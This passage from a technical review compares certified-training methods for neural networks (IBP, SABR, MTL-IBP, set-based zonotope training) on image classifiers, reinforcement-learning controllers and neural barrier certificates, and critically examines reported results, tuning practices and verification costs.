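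The range of settings matters as much as the number of trials. CROWN-IBP's new setting at 2/255 still gives the clean loss about 63% of the weight at the end of training, while the earlier grid search allowed at most 30%. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues also left out a shortcut for computing the bounds because CROWN-IBP generally did better without it.

Their own search ranges may have been too narrow in places. They limited SABR's small boxes to half the training radius, and their listed network with the highest verified accuracy at 8/255 is at that limit. The grid-search network had used boxes of 70% of the radius and reached 0.4 points more verified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the best SABR and MTL-IBP settings were at or near the lower limit of 0.001, which makes them almost pure adversarial training. Wider ranges might improve these fronts further.

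### Which differences remain

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR and MTL-IBP have complementary strengths at small radii. The results on TinyImageNet support this, since MTL-IBP reached the highest verified accuracy, 30.7%, while SABR reached 42.1% clean accuracy with 27.4% verified. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR's advantage is clear. One SABR network had 82.0% clean and 64.1% verified accuracy, both higher than an MTL-IBP network's 81.5% and 62.8%. MTL-IBP's highest verified accuracy exceeded SABR's by 0.12 points, or 12 images.

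Progress has stalled at 8/255, where the highest verified accuracy on any front was 35.7%, from MTL-IBP, and plain IBP came within 0.4 points of it. IBP was even the better choice for high clean accuracy. One IBP network classified 62.2% of clean images correctly and verified 28.3%, while a SABR network with about the same verified accuracy classified 59.1% of clean images correctly. On MNIST at 0.3, all the methods except CROWN-IBP had nearly the same front.

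The methods also tend to succeed and fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues tried to verify six differently trained networks on each CIFAR-10 test image at 2/255. They verified all six on 4,311 images and none on 2,350. If failures were independent across networks, the expected counts would be about 507 and 35.

### Tuning on the test set

Both groups chose settings by their accuracy on the test images, as is common in this field. This inflates the results, because some settings do well on those particular images by chance. To check the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. On the test images, the resulting fronts were always worse at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255, than the fronts tuned on those images. Some of the difference could also come from training on fewer images, if the final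 networks never saw the ones set aside.

Each trial also used a single training run, so a lucky run could put a setting on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the settings on the fronts with three random seeds, some were no longer on the front. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as ties.

Tuning on the test set probably distorts the ranking of the methods less than it distorts their accuracies, since every method had the same number of trials. It may slightly favour SABR and MTL-IBP, which have 14 adjustable settings each, while IBP has 12.

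### What a complete proof costs

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 877 hours training and provisionally scoring 1,200 networks, then 3,883 hours running the complete verifier on 42 of them. An MTL-IBP network took about 131 hours on average to verify on the 10,000 test images, and an IBP network took about 21 hours. Each run used one Nvidia H100 GPU.

On CIFAR-10, reducing the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 produced nearly the same fronts. Total time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, though Kaulen and colleagues describe them as more than tenfold. They call on researchers to return to networks that are quick to verify, instead of extending time limits to verify a few more images.

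The ranking changes completely with fast verifiers. Mao and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with two fast verifiers and one complete verifier. One of the methods they included, TAPS, uses intervals for the first part of the network and attacks for the rest. STAPS does the same on a small box like SABR's.

| Training | Clean | Verified by intervals | Verified by CROWN-IBP | Verified completely |
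|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| TAPS | 74.4% | 28.2% | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| STAPS | 77.1% | 0.7% | 30.9% | 64.2% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

The order under interval verification is the reverse of the order under complete verification. Interval bounds leave 3.4% of the ReLUs undecided in the MTL-IBP network, compared with 1.3% in the IBP network. When Mao and colleagues sampled perturbed inputs, only 1.5% of the MTL-IBP network's ReLUs changed state. Many of the other undecided ReLUs probably never change state, so a tighter method than a single interval pass can decide them.

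These settings were the best for complete verification. SABR and MTL-IBP become IBP at one end of their range of settings, so with other settings they could do at least as well as IBP under fast verification. But their reported advantage in the literature depends on running a slow verifier after training.

### How the retuned results compare with set-based training

Koller and colleagues used fast-verified accuracy, so the interval results can be compared with theirs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their best set-based network, a small one with $\tau = 0.1$, reached 41.6%, with a clean accuracy of 54.9%. The retuned IBP network reached 54.2% with intervals alone, with a clean accuracy of 67.5%, both more than 12 points higher.

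This comparison is not controlled, since CNN7 has over ten million weights and the training settings and verifiers also differ. But the gap is much larger than the one between set-based training and SABR in Koller and colleagues' tests. Since SABR's 39.96% was the highest fast-verified accuracy in those tests, their IBP network was also far below what IBP can reach. Their CIFAR-10 results therefore don't show that set-based training can compete with well-tuned IBP, even when verification is limited to a single pass. A larger network and the same tuning might also raise the set-based results, but neither retuned comparison tested this.

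Complete verification can be quick. Mao and colleagues took about 42 minutes to check an IBP-trained digit classifier at a radius of 0.1, and proved robustness for 98.3% of the test images. Koller and colleagues' zonotope passes on set-based networks took about 30 minutes for 10,000 digits and verified between 95.9% and 97.1% of them. On TinyImageNet, the complete check of the IBP network took about 82 minutes and verified 19.8% of the images, while set-based training had a fast-verified accuracy of 0.02%. The hardware differed, so the times are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a network with tight interval bounds can be quick to verify completely because few images need much splitting.

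### Accuracy under attack

Researchers commonly assume that training a network so that its robustness can be proved makes it weaker against actual attacks. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), by De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, reports that the bound-trained networks it examined were less accurate under attack than networks trained against multi-step attacks.

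The retuned networks confirm this at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 72.4% for PGD training, 67.7% for MTL-IBP and 56.1% for IBP. On TinyImageNet, PGD training reached 33.2% and MTL-IBP 28.5%. However, the complete verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for the PGD-trained networks, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

At larger radii, bound-based training slightly outperformed PGD training but trailed EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR reached 36.1%, compared with 35.9% for PGD training and 42.5% for EDAC. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS reached 94.7%, compared with 93.8% for PGD training and 95.0% for EDAC. The PGD baseline on CIFAR-10 was also weak. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma and colleagues obtained 40.1% at 8/255 by training the same seven-layer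 architecture against ten-step PGD.

They similarly criticise results favouring IBP in the appendix of *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. IBP beat adversarial training there by 32.5% to 30.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the methods used different training schedules and optimisers. Comparing attack accuracies requires a well-trained adversarial baseline, just as comparing proofs requires well-tuned bounds.

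### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a single-step attack takes much less computation than training against PGD, but it can fail abruptly. The network stays accurate against the single-step attack while its accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero, often within a few passes through the data. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting and link it to networks that stop being nearly linear around the training inputs, where one gradient no longer points towards the worst perturbation.

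De Palma and colleagues tested whether small output bounds prevent the failure. They trained an 18-layer residual network (whose layers have shortcut connections) and convolutional networks with five and seven layers. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the radii went up to 24/255. They measured attack accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. For most comparisons, they tuned the methods on separate validation images.

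With plain FGSM, the residual network lost its resistance to PGD about halfway through training at 8/255, and by the third pass through the data at 24/255. Adding a bound term to the loss prevented the collapse at both radii. De Palma and colleagues tried MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and their cheaper substitute, ForwAbs, which penalises the size of an output set instead of a worst-case loss:

$$L(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) + \lambda \sum_{a} w_a, \qquad w = 2\varepsilon\,|W_n| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\mathbf{1}$$

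The $W_k$ are the weight matrices, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $w_a$ is the interval width output $a$ would have if every ReLU passed its input on unchanged. For the small network with two ReLUs at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, both widths are 1.6, while ordinary interval arithmetic gives 1.6 and 1.3.

The next experiments used N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the single step and so resists collapse at smaller radii. The table shows attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the seven-layer network after 160 passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

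| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Clean at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 57.5% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 30.2% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 49.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 40.0% |
| IBP | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 23.5% |

Exp-IBP beat five-step PGD at every radius. Plain IBP, which uses no attacks, beat ten-step PGD at 24/255, but its lead at 16/255 is within the variation between runs. At 24/255, intervals alone verified 16.6% of the images, so a stronger attack could lower IBP's figure by at most 0.2 points, but there is no such guarantee for the PGD figures.

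IBP's win at 24/255 has little practical value, though. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust and gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, and IBP scores less than seven points higher. IBP's clean accuracy is also 16 points below that of ten-step PGD.

The benefit depends heavily on the network and dataset. At 24/255 with a shorter training schedule, Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD on the five-layer network, both at 15.3%, but trailed it by 13.7% to 15.8% on the residual network. Before training, the average IBP loss is about $10^4$ for the five-layer network and $2 \times 10^{16}$ for the residual one, so training must sacrifice much more to tighten the deeper network's bounds. On CIFAR-100, the bound terms prevented collapse, but multi-step PGD did better on every network. On SVHN, MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255, while N-FGSM alone did not.

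Bound terms can also reduce accuracy under attack where single-step training already works. De Palma and colleagues compared published bound-trained networks with networks trained only against a single-step attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack-only network reached 74.5%, compared with 69.3% for bound training. At 8/255, the attack-only network collapsed to 0%, while the best bound-trained network reached 36.5%.

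Of the methods in these experiments, ForwAbs is the most similar to set-based training, because it penalizes the size of an output set and ignores the label. At 8/255, it barely changed accuracy under attack, which was 37.9%, against 37.8% for N-FGSM alone. This agrees with Koller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 series, in which raising the weight on the set size never made the network noticeably more accurate under attack. For the seven-layer network in the table, the penalty helped only at the two larger radii, where N-FGSM collapsed. On SVHN, where N-FGSM never collapsed, ForwAbs still gave small but consistent gains. The size penalty in set-based training might also protect against collapse when the input sets are built from FGSM attacks, but Koller and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 only at 2/255, where catastrophic overfitting is unlikely.

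## Verified performance of reinforcement-learning controllers

The size penalty should suit controllers better than classifiers, because all variation in a controller's output matters. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2026) extends set-based training to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It tests the method on small simulated machines, for which a program can compute bounds on everything the machine might do over several seconds.

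### Actor and critic

They build on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for actions that vary continuously. It trains two networks. The actor $\mu$ maps the current state $s$, such as positions and speeds, to an action $a$. The critic $Q$ estimates the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with each step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the critic's estimate towards

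$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s'))$$

and adjusts the actor so that its action raises $Q(s, a)$. The program keeps past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it.

The set-based version assumes that each measured coordinate of the state may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. The possible observations form a box, and propagating it through the actor as a zonotope gives a set that encloses every action the actor could take. The simulator executes only the centre of this set, plus random noise for exploration. Training therefore never simulates sensor errors and relies on the sets for robustness.

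As in the classifiers, the error bands shift the centre, so it can differ from the action the trained actor would take at $s$. Wendl and colleagues prove that the centre of a ReLU's enclosure equals the ReLU's average output when its input is uniformly distributed over its range. Training at the centre therefore resembles training on the actor's average action under random sensor noise. The match is only approximate for a whole network, because the inputs to later layers are not uniformly distributed.

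### The log-diameter penalty

Instead of the F-radius, the penalty uses the logarithm of the enclosure's width $d$, which is twice the sum of the absolute generator entries. If the critic's output enclosure has centre $c$, its loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c - y)^2 + \frac{\eta_Q}{\varepsilon} \ln d$$

In the simpler variant, the actor maximises the critic's estimate at the centre $c_A$ of the action set, minus a similar penalty for each action:

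$$Q(s, c_A) - \frac{\eta_\mu}{\varepsilon} \sum_i \ln d_i$$

The settings $\eta_Q$ and $\eta_\mu$ control the strength of the penalties. Set-based backpropagation then carries the gradients to the weights.

The logarithm comes from a probabilistic argument. If the output is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width $d$, its density is $1/d$, and maximising that density means minimising $\ln d$. This motivates the loss but doesn't prove it is the right one, since a network's outputs need not be uniformly distributed.

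For one output with generators 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient of the log-diameter $\ln d$ is 2.5 with respect to each generator. The gradient of the F-radius is three times as large for the longer generator as for the shorter one. The log-diameter therefore puts relatively more weight on small relaxation errors, as a bound loss does.

However, the logarithm has no minimum, so a controller that ignores its sensors and always gives the same command has an output width of zero and an infinitely good score. Only the critic's estimate counteracts this, so $\eta_\mu$ has to stay small. In Wendl and colleagues' tests, very large values slowed learning or prevented it from converging.

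Their simplest task shows what the penalty does to a controller. A drone moves only vertically, with altitude $z$ and velocity $v$ measured from a hovering target, and its acceleration is $10a + 0.19$. Suppose a linear controller chooses

$$a = -0.019 - 0.4z - 0.4v$$

so that the acceleration is $-4z - 4v$. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1, the action varies by up to 0.08 either way and the acceleration by up to 0.8 m/s². Halving both factors of 0.4 halves these ranges and lowers $\ln d$ by 0.69. With the published settings, $\eta_\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the actor gains as much from this as from 0.69 extra units of estimated return. But the drone now accelerates towards its target only half as strongly.

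A smaller action set doesn't necessarily keep the drone closer to its target either. If the altimeter always reads 0.1 m too high, the drone settles 0.1 m too low with both controllers. The penalty measures how much one sensor error changes one action, but safety depends on how such changes accumulate over a flight.

Later work includes the accumulated effect in training. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes controllers trained with a penalty on the growth of the set of reachable states over many steps, with a schedule that adjusts the horizon and the perturbations during training. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), Xu, Serry and colleagues work backwards from the target to compute sets of states from which some permitted action leads safely toward it, then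 train a network to steer through these sets. Their final guarantee is statistical because the network may not have learned the right action everywhere.

### Sets through one network or both

The simpler variant, SA-PC, passes sets through the actor and single points through the critic. SA-SC also passes the observation box and the action set through the critic, and penalises the width of the critic's output. Its actor's actions can therefore vary freely if the variation hardly changes the predicted return. SA-SC differs from SA-PC much as a bound loss differs from the F-radius in classification, where only the bound loss ignores harmless variation.

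The critic's own penalty can undermine this advantage, because a critic with a small output set may no longer respond to the actions it evaluates. With $\eta_Q = 1$, performance at small perturbations fell and training had trouble converging. The best value was 0.01, and verified performance declined at smaller values.

A weight $\omega$ mixes the two penalties in the actor's update, with $\omega = 1$ giving SA-PC and $\omega = 0$ giving SA-SC. SA-PC produced the most cautious controllers, which performed best at large perturbations but worse at small ones. On the vertical drone, the SA-PC controller flew more slowly and reached its target later, as the linear example suggests. Intermediate values of $\omega$ recovered performance at small perturbations and kept much of the robustness, but any value below 1 requires sets in the critic.

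### A guaranteed lower bound on return

Wendl and colleagues evaluate a finished controller with reachability analysis, which computes an enclosure of every state the system could reach. At each control step, the program widens the current set of states by the sensor error and passes it through the actor. It then solves the equations of motion for all the resulting states and actions together, which gives the set of states for the next step. Any looseness in the enclosures can grow from step to step, because a wider action set leads to a wider set of later states, which then produces a still wider action set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods that enclosed a controller's output in a box often had large errors of this kind.

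In these tasks the reward is minus a weighted distance from the target state $s^*$. If $\mathcal{S}_t$ encloses all states at time $t$, the return is at least

$$\underline{V} = -\sum_t \gamma^t \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}_t} w^\top |s - s^*|$$

where $w$ holds the weights. This number is the verified performance. It plays the same role as verified accuracy, since the true worst return can be higher but not lower. It can be pessimistic even when every set is exact, because it adds up the worst states at different times as if one run could visit them all.

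The return measured under attack is an upper limit on the worst-case return, just as accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

The printed formula for evaluating $\underline{V}$ contains a mistake. It replaces the maximum with the weighted distance at the centre plus half the width of the set $w^\top \mathcal{S}_t$. Suppose the set is centred on the target and has one generator, $(0.1,\ -0.1)$, with both weights equal to 1. The furthest state has a weighted distance of 0.2, but the formula gives zero because the generator's two entries cancel. Taking absolute values before adding the coordinates would be safe.

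If the program follows the printed formula, some reported values could be higher than can be guaranteed. The effect is negligible for the vertical drone and the pendulum, where velocity has a weight of 0.01, but it could matter for the two tasks with two equally weighted position coordinates. The same formula would apply to every training method, so it probably does not explain their ranking.

### What the controllers achieved

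The four main benchmarks were the vertical drone, a second drone that moves in a vertical plane, an inverted pendulum, and a vehicle that has to drive around an obstacle. The actor and critic each had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 ReLUs, and the actor's output passed through tanh. Wendl and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and reported means with 95% confidence intervals. All the set-based runs used the same $\eta_\mu$ and $\eta_Q$, whereas the image classifiers needed a different $\tau$ for each dataset. However, Wendl and colleagues studied the effect of $\eta_\mu$ on the vertical drone, which is also one of the benchmarks.

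The competitors included standard DDPG, three versions of it trained on attacked observations, and RORL, which smooths the networks using adversarial perturbations. The three attacks were Naive and the gradient-based Grad, both from earlier work, and MAD, which searches for the observation that changes the action most.

Reachability analysis could verify the set-trained controllers at perturbations up to nine times larger than it could for the other controllers. On the vertical drone, the reachable set of the SA-PC controller stayed small enough to prove that the drone remains stable even at a perturbation radius of 0.15, beyond the training radius of 0.1. The results were similar with TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses two critics.

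Controllers trained on Naive or Grad attacks outperformed standard controllers under those same attacks. But neither they nor the MAD-trained controllers had better verified performance than standard controllers on any of the benchmarks. Wendl and colleagues conclude that methods based on adversarial inputs "only improve against their adversarial attack method".

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because a low verified return can mean either that a controller is vulnerable or that its enclosures are loose. Like the TRADES classifiers, the attack-trained controllers may be more robust than anyone has proved. Finding out would require testing them against stronger attacks or splitting their state sets until each proof succeeds or a real failure is found.

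Wendl and colleagues do not describe any of the competitors as trained on bounds. They cite earlier work on training agents with abstract interpretation but do not test it. The results therefore show that set-based training makes controllers much easier to verify than standard or attack-based training does, but not whether zonotopes or the log-diameter penalty are better than interval bound propagation, which was a strong competitor in image classification. One informative test would train the actor with the same penalty computed from interval widths. Another would train it on a lower bound of the critic's estimate.

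The training loss rewards the return at the centre and penalises width. It contains no worst-case term, although Wendl and colleagues wrote in a 2024 preprint that their method maximises "the worst-case reward". In the published paper, they acknowledge that training does not guarantee a robust controller, so each controller still needs a separate proof.

### Do other verifiers benefit?

CORA, the program that computes the verified performance, comes from the same group as the training method and also uses zonotopes. The training might therefore have adapted the controllers to zonotope computations, as IBP can adapt a classifier to intervals. Koller and colleagues expect set-based training to avoid this problem because larger sets make most verification methods less precise, not only their own.

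Wendl and colleagues tested this with four tools on the obstacle task:

| Tool | How it encloses the network | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | 423.45 s | 1.99 s |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds | 130.12 s | 20.65 s |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | not verified | 4.49 s |
| NNV | star sets | not verified | 1,903.24 s |

Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the weights $\beta_j$, and star sets add linear constraints on them. All four verification tools verified the set-trained controller, but only two verified the standard one. CORA was 213 times faster on the set-trained controller than on the standard one, and CROWN-Reach was six times faster.

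The four tools are not fully independent. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) state in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that JuliaReach uses zonotopes to analyse the network, although Wendl and colleagues present it as a tool that does not rely on them. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) explain in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that NNV has its own method for enclosing the network's outputs but relies on CORA for nonlinear equations of motion. CROWN-Reach is the best check on whether the benefit is specific to zonotopes, because it combines linear bounds for the network with a different method for the motion. Its sixfold speed-up is good evidence that it is not, though the speed-up is far smaller than CORA's.

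Splitting accounts for part of the difference. Manzanas Lopez et al. (2025) report that CROWN-Reach divided the starting positions into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one. CORA could verify the standard controller only by splitting repeatedly. A year earlier, CORA failed to verify the standard controller but verified the set-trained one in 13.93 seconds. The number of tools that can verify the standard controller therefore depends on how much splitting their developers allow.

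These figures come from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, which introduced the obstacle task in 2024 to compare training methods. The vehicle starts anywhere in a square 0.2 wide. It must avoid the obstacle for six seconds and finish within 0.5 of the goal in each position coordinate. The competition supplies one controller per training method, each with two hidden layers of 64 units rather than one of 64 and one of 32. CORA's times in Wendl and colleagues' table match the 2025 competition results to the hundredth of a second, so the cross-tool test evidently used these two controllers.

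The test used only one controller of each kind, so the difference could come from chance in a single training run rather than from the training method. In the 2026 competition, CORA again took far longer on the standard controller (411.6 seconds) than on the set-trained one (2.3 seconds), but this was on the same task. The specification covers uncertain starting positions and leaves out sensor error at later steps, which the training was meant to withstand. The test answers the concern about a tailor-made verifier only for one vehicle with four state variables. Repeating it with several random seeds, and with controllers trained on interval bounds, would show how general the result is.

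### Time, memory and larger machines

| Task | Standard | Grad | SA-PC | SA-SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 1.58 | 1.98 | 2.77 | 7.92 |
| Pendulum | 1.82 | 2.02 | 2.87 | 7.66 |
| Obstacle task | 2.35 | 2.84 | 4.35 | 12.43 |
| Hopper | 44.70 | 69.97 | 343.56 | – |

The times are in seconds for ten rounds of training. Wendl and colleagues used different hardware for Hopper, so times are comparable only within a row. On the three small tasks, SA-PC took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training, and SA-SC took 4 to 5 times as long.

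SA-SC also needs far more memory because it stores whole action sets in the replay buffer. For the vertical drone, an action set can have 99 generators: two from the observations, 96 from the hidden units and one from the tanh. Each stored action could then need 100 numbers instead of one, in a buffer that holds up to a million steps.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has more complicated dynamics and larger state and action spaces than the small tasks. On Hopper, SA-PC took 7.7 times as long as standard training and 2.6 times as long as MAD training. Wendl and colleagues call this a "moderate increase", a description that fits the small tasks much better than Hopper.

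No available tool can compute reachable sets for Hopper, so the evidence comes only from attacks and random noise. For each perturbation size, Wendl and colleagues recorded the worst return in 50 runs under the MAD attack and in 200 runs with uniform noise. The SA-PC controllers did better than the others under both, and even without noise their worst returns were higher than those of the controllers trained for robustness at single points. This suggests that the size penalty can help a larger controller resist perturbations, and that the resulting caution need not reduce its performance. But each figure is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, and Wendl and colleagues consider such evidence insufficient when it favours attack-trained controllers.

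The difficulty extends beyond Hopper. Xu and colleagues observe that reachability methods for neural controllers still scale poorly to systems with many state variables and to long time horizons. Images make the problem worse. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes sets only through the part of a camera-guided controller after its image encoder.

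A successful proof applies only to the equations of motion and error limits that the verifier assumed. A real drone with a worn motor or a larger sensor error than assumed can leave the computed sets. Engineers can reduce this risk by fitting the model to measurements, choosing its error limits so that the reachable sets contain every recorded run, but the drone can still leave these sets under conditions that the recordings don't cover.

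## Safety certificates and camera-guided robots

Unlike reachability analysis, a barrier certificate can prove that a system stays safe indefinitely without following it through time. It is a function of the state whose zero level separates the unsafe states from every state the system can reach. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to serve as this function. A loss of zero proves that the system is safe, which is not true of the set-based loss for classifiers.

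### The conditions for a barrier

Suppose the state $x$ of a system changes at the rate $f(x)$. A differentiable function $B$ is a barrier certificate if

$$\begin{aligned} B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state,} \\ B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every initial state,} \\ \nabla B(x) \cdot f(x) &< 0 && \text{for every state with } B(x) = 0. \end{aligned}$$

The product in the last line is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. For the system to get from an initial state to an unsafe one, $B$ would have to rise from zero or below to a positive value. It cannot, because $B$ is falling whenever it equals zero.

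One of the test systems, Ratschan (3D), is simple enough to certify by hand. Its three coordinates range from $-0.3$ to 0.3 and change at the rates

$$\dot{x}_1 = 1 + \frac{x_2 + x_3}{100}, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_3, \qquad \dot{x}_3 = -10 \sin x_2 - x_2$$

The system starts with $x_1$ between $-0.3$ and 0 and the other coordinates between $-0.2$ and 0.3. It is unsafe if $x_1$ is between $-0.2$ and $-0.15$ while the others are between $-0.3$ and $-0.25$. The following function meets all three conditions:

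$$B(x) = -0.31\,x_1 - x_2 - 0.295$$

The certificate is at least 0.0015 on the unsafe set and at most $-0.002$ on the initial set. Its rate of change is $-0.31\,\dot{x}_1 - x_3$. Since $\dot{x}_1$ is at least 0.994 and $x_3$ is at least $-0.3$, this rate is at most $-0.008$ everywhere in the box.

The proof covers only motion inside the box. From the permitted starting values $x_2 = -0.2$ and $x_3 = 0.3$, $x_3$ rises at a rate of about 2.2, so the system leaves the box immediately. The conditions do not rule out the system later re-entering on the wrong side of the barrier.

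### Why zero loss is a proof

The loss has one term for each condition. The program passes the unsafe set and the initial set through the network as zonotopes. It takes the lowest value $\underline{B}_U$ of the unsafe set's enclosure and the highest value $\overline{B}_I$ of the initial set's enclosure. It also covers the zero-level set, where $B(x) = 0$, with smaller sets and computes an upper limit $\overline{D}_i$ on the rate of change of $B$ over each one. The loss is

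$$\max(0,\ \delta - \underline{B}_U) \;+\; \max(0,\ \overline{B}_I) \;+\; \sum_i \max(0,\ \overline{D}_i + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number that enforces the two strict inequalities.

The zero-level set is the difficult part, because it can be curved and it moves whenever training changes the weights. At each step, the program starts from the whole state space, cuts it into pieces and discards those where $B$ cannot be zero. Within a piece, the zonotope weights $\beta_j$ describe the position of the state. If the output enclosure has centre $c$, generators $g_j$ for these weights and relaxation errors that add up to $e$, then $B$ can be zero only where

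$$\Big|\, c + \sum_j g_j \beta_j \,\Big| \le e$$

The test keeps a strip of the piece and removes the rest. The program can split the strip and repeat the test, so that the union of the remaining zonotopes fits the surface more and more closely. Koller, Ladner and Althoff had developed the test for their verifier in *Out of the Shadows*.

To bound the rate of change of $B$ on each zonotope, the program encloses the gradient of $B$ by working backwards through the network. It encloses the system's motion with interval arithmetic and multiplies the two sets.

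No term of the loss can be negative, so if the loss is zero, every term is zero. The enclosures then guarantee the three conditions at every unsafe state, every initial state and every state on the zero-level set. The proof needs no separate verifier because computing the loss already includes the set computations a verifier would perform.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and the program must return the weights for which it computed zero loss. But the printed algorithm updates the weights once more before it stops. With plain gradient descent, this update would change nothing because the gradient is zero. But the experiments use Adam, an optimiser whose momentum can keep moving the weights, so the final network might no longer satisfy the conditions.

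Like bound-based training, this loss penalises worst-case bounds, but only until they are good enough. It has no F-radius term or other penalty on the size of a set, so its success is evidence for training with zonotopes but not for the size penalty that Koller and colleagues use in classification.

### Results on 13 systems

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine dimensions. For each system, they trained ten networks starting from different random weights, and every run produced a valid certificate. They compared the method with FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training on sampled states and searching for counterexamples.

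| System | Dimensions | Hidden layers in B | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | 0 | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 100% |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 1 | 0.6 s | 2.8 s | 100% |
| Peruffo | 4 | 0 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% |
| Peruffo | 6 | 0 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s | 70% |
| Peruffo | 8 | 0 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% |
| Darboux | 2 | 1 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s | 90% |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1 | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 100% |
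| Lyapunov | 3 | 1 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 100% |
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% |
| Ratschan (four systems) | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | 0.5–1.1 s | 0.9–1.6 s | 100% |

Set-based training was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems, although the paper's text describes FOSSIL as "consistently slower". FOSSIL ran on a more powerful processor. Set-based training had its clearest advantage on nonlinear systems whose certificates needed hidden layers, and it was about 190 times faster on Exponential.

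The results give little evidence of how the method scales to difficult high-dimensional systems. Every system with more than three dimensions had a certificate with no hidden layers, so its zero-level set is flat, its gradient is constant, and a zonotope passes through it without relaxation error. The certificate worked out by hand above also proves the five-, seven- and nine-dimensional Ratschan systems safe, because it need not depend on the additional coordinates.

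A curved zero-level set in many dimensions would be much harder to cover. Each training step takes time proportional to the number of zonotopes in the cover. Cutting every coordinate into eight parts gives 64 pieces in two dimensions, 4,096 in four and about 134 million in nine. For the systems with six or more dimensions, Kranzlmüller and colleagues cut along only two coordinates at a time.

The perfect success rate also depends on settings chosen separately for each system. In other tests on Exponential, certificates without hidden layers never succeeded within 10,000 passes, and the best of the other configurations succeeded in 90% of runs. Networks with one or two hidden layers often failed even on the linear four-dimensional Peruffo system, which a network without hidden layers solved every time. A failed run does not show that the system is unsafe, because a different network or a finer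 cover might produce a proof.

### Exact non-convex sets

Each zonotope is convex, so a curved surface needs many of them. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can be non-convex. A hybrid zonotope has ordinary weights between $-1$ and 1 and additional weights that must equal either $-1$ or 1. For an undecided ReLU, one of these two-valued weights can select the active or inactive case, so the output set is exact and needs no error band, even when the input set is non-convex.

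The disadvantage is that the number of possible cases can double with every undecided ReLU. Checking whether the output set touches an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Chung and Kousik therefore train on a linear relaxation of this problem and run the exact check separately. The method is useful when an unsafe region has a shape that a convex enclosure would cover too loosely, but their networks had at most 240 neurons, far fewer than typical image classifiers.

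### Covering a whole region

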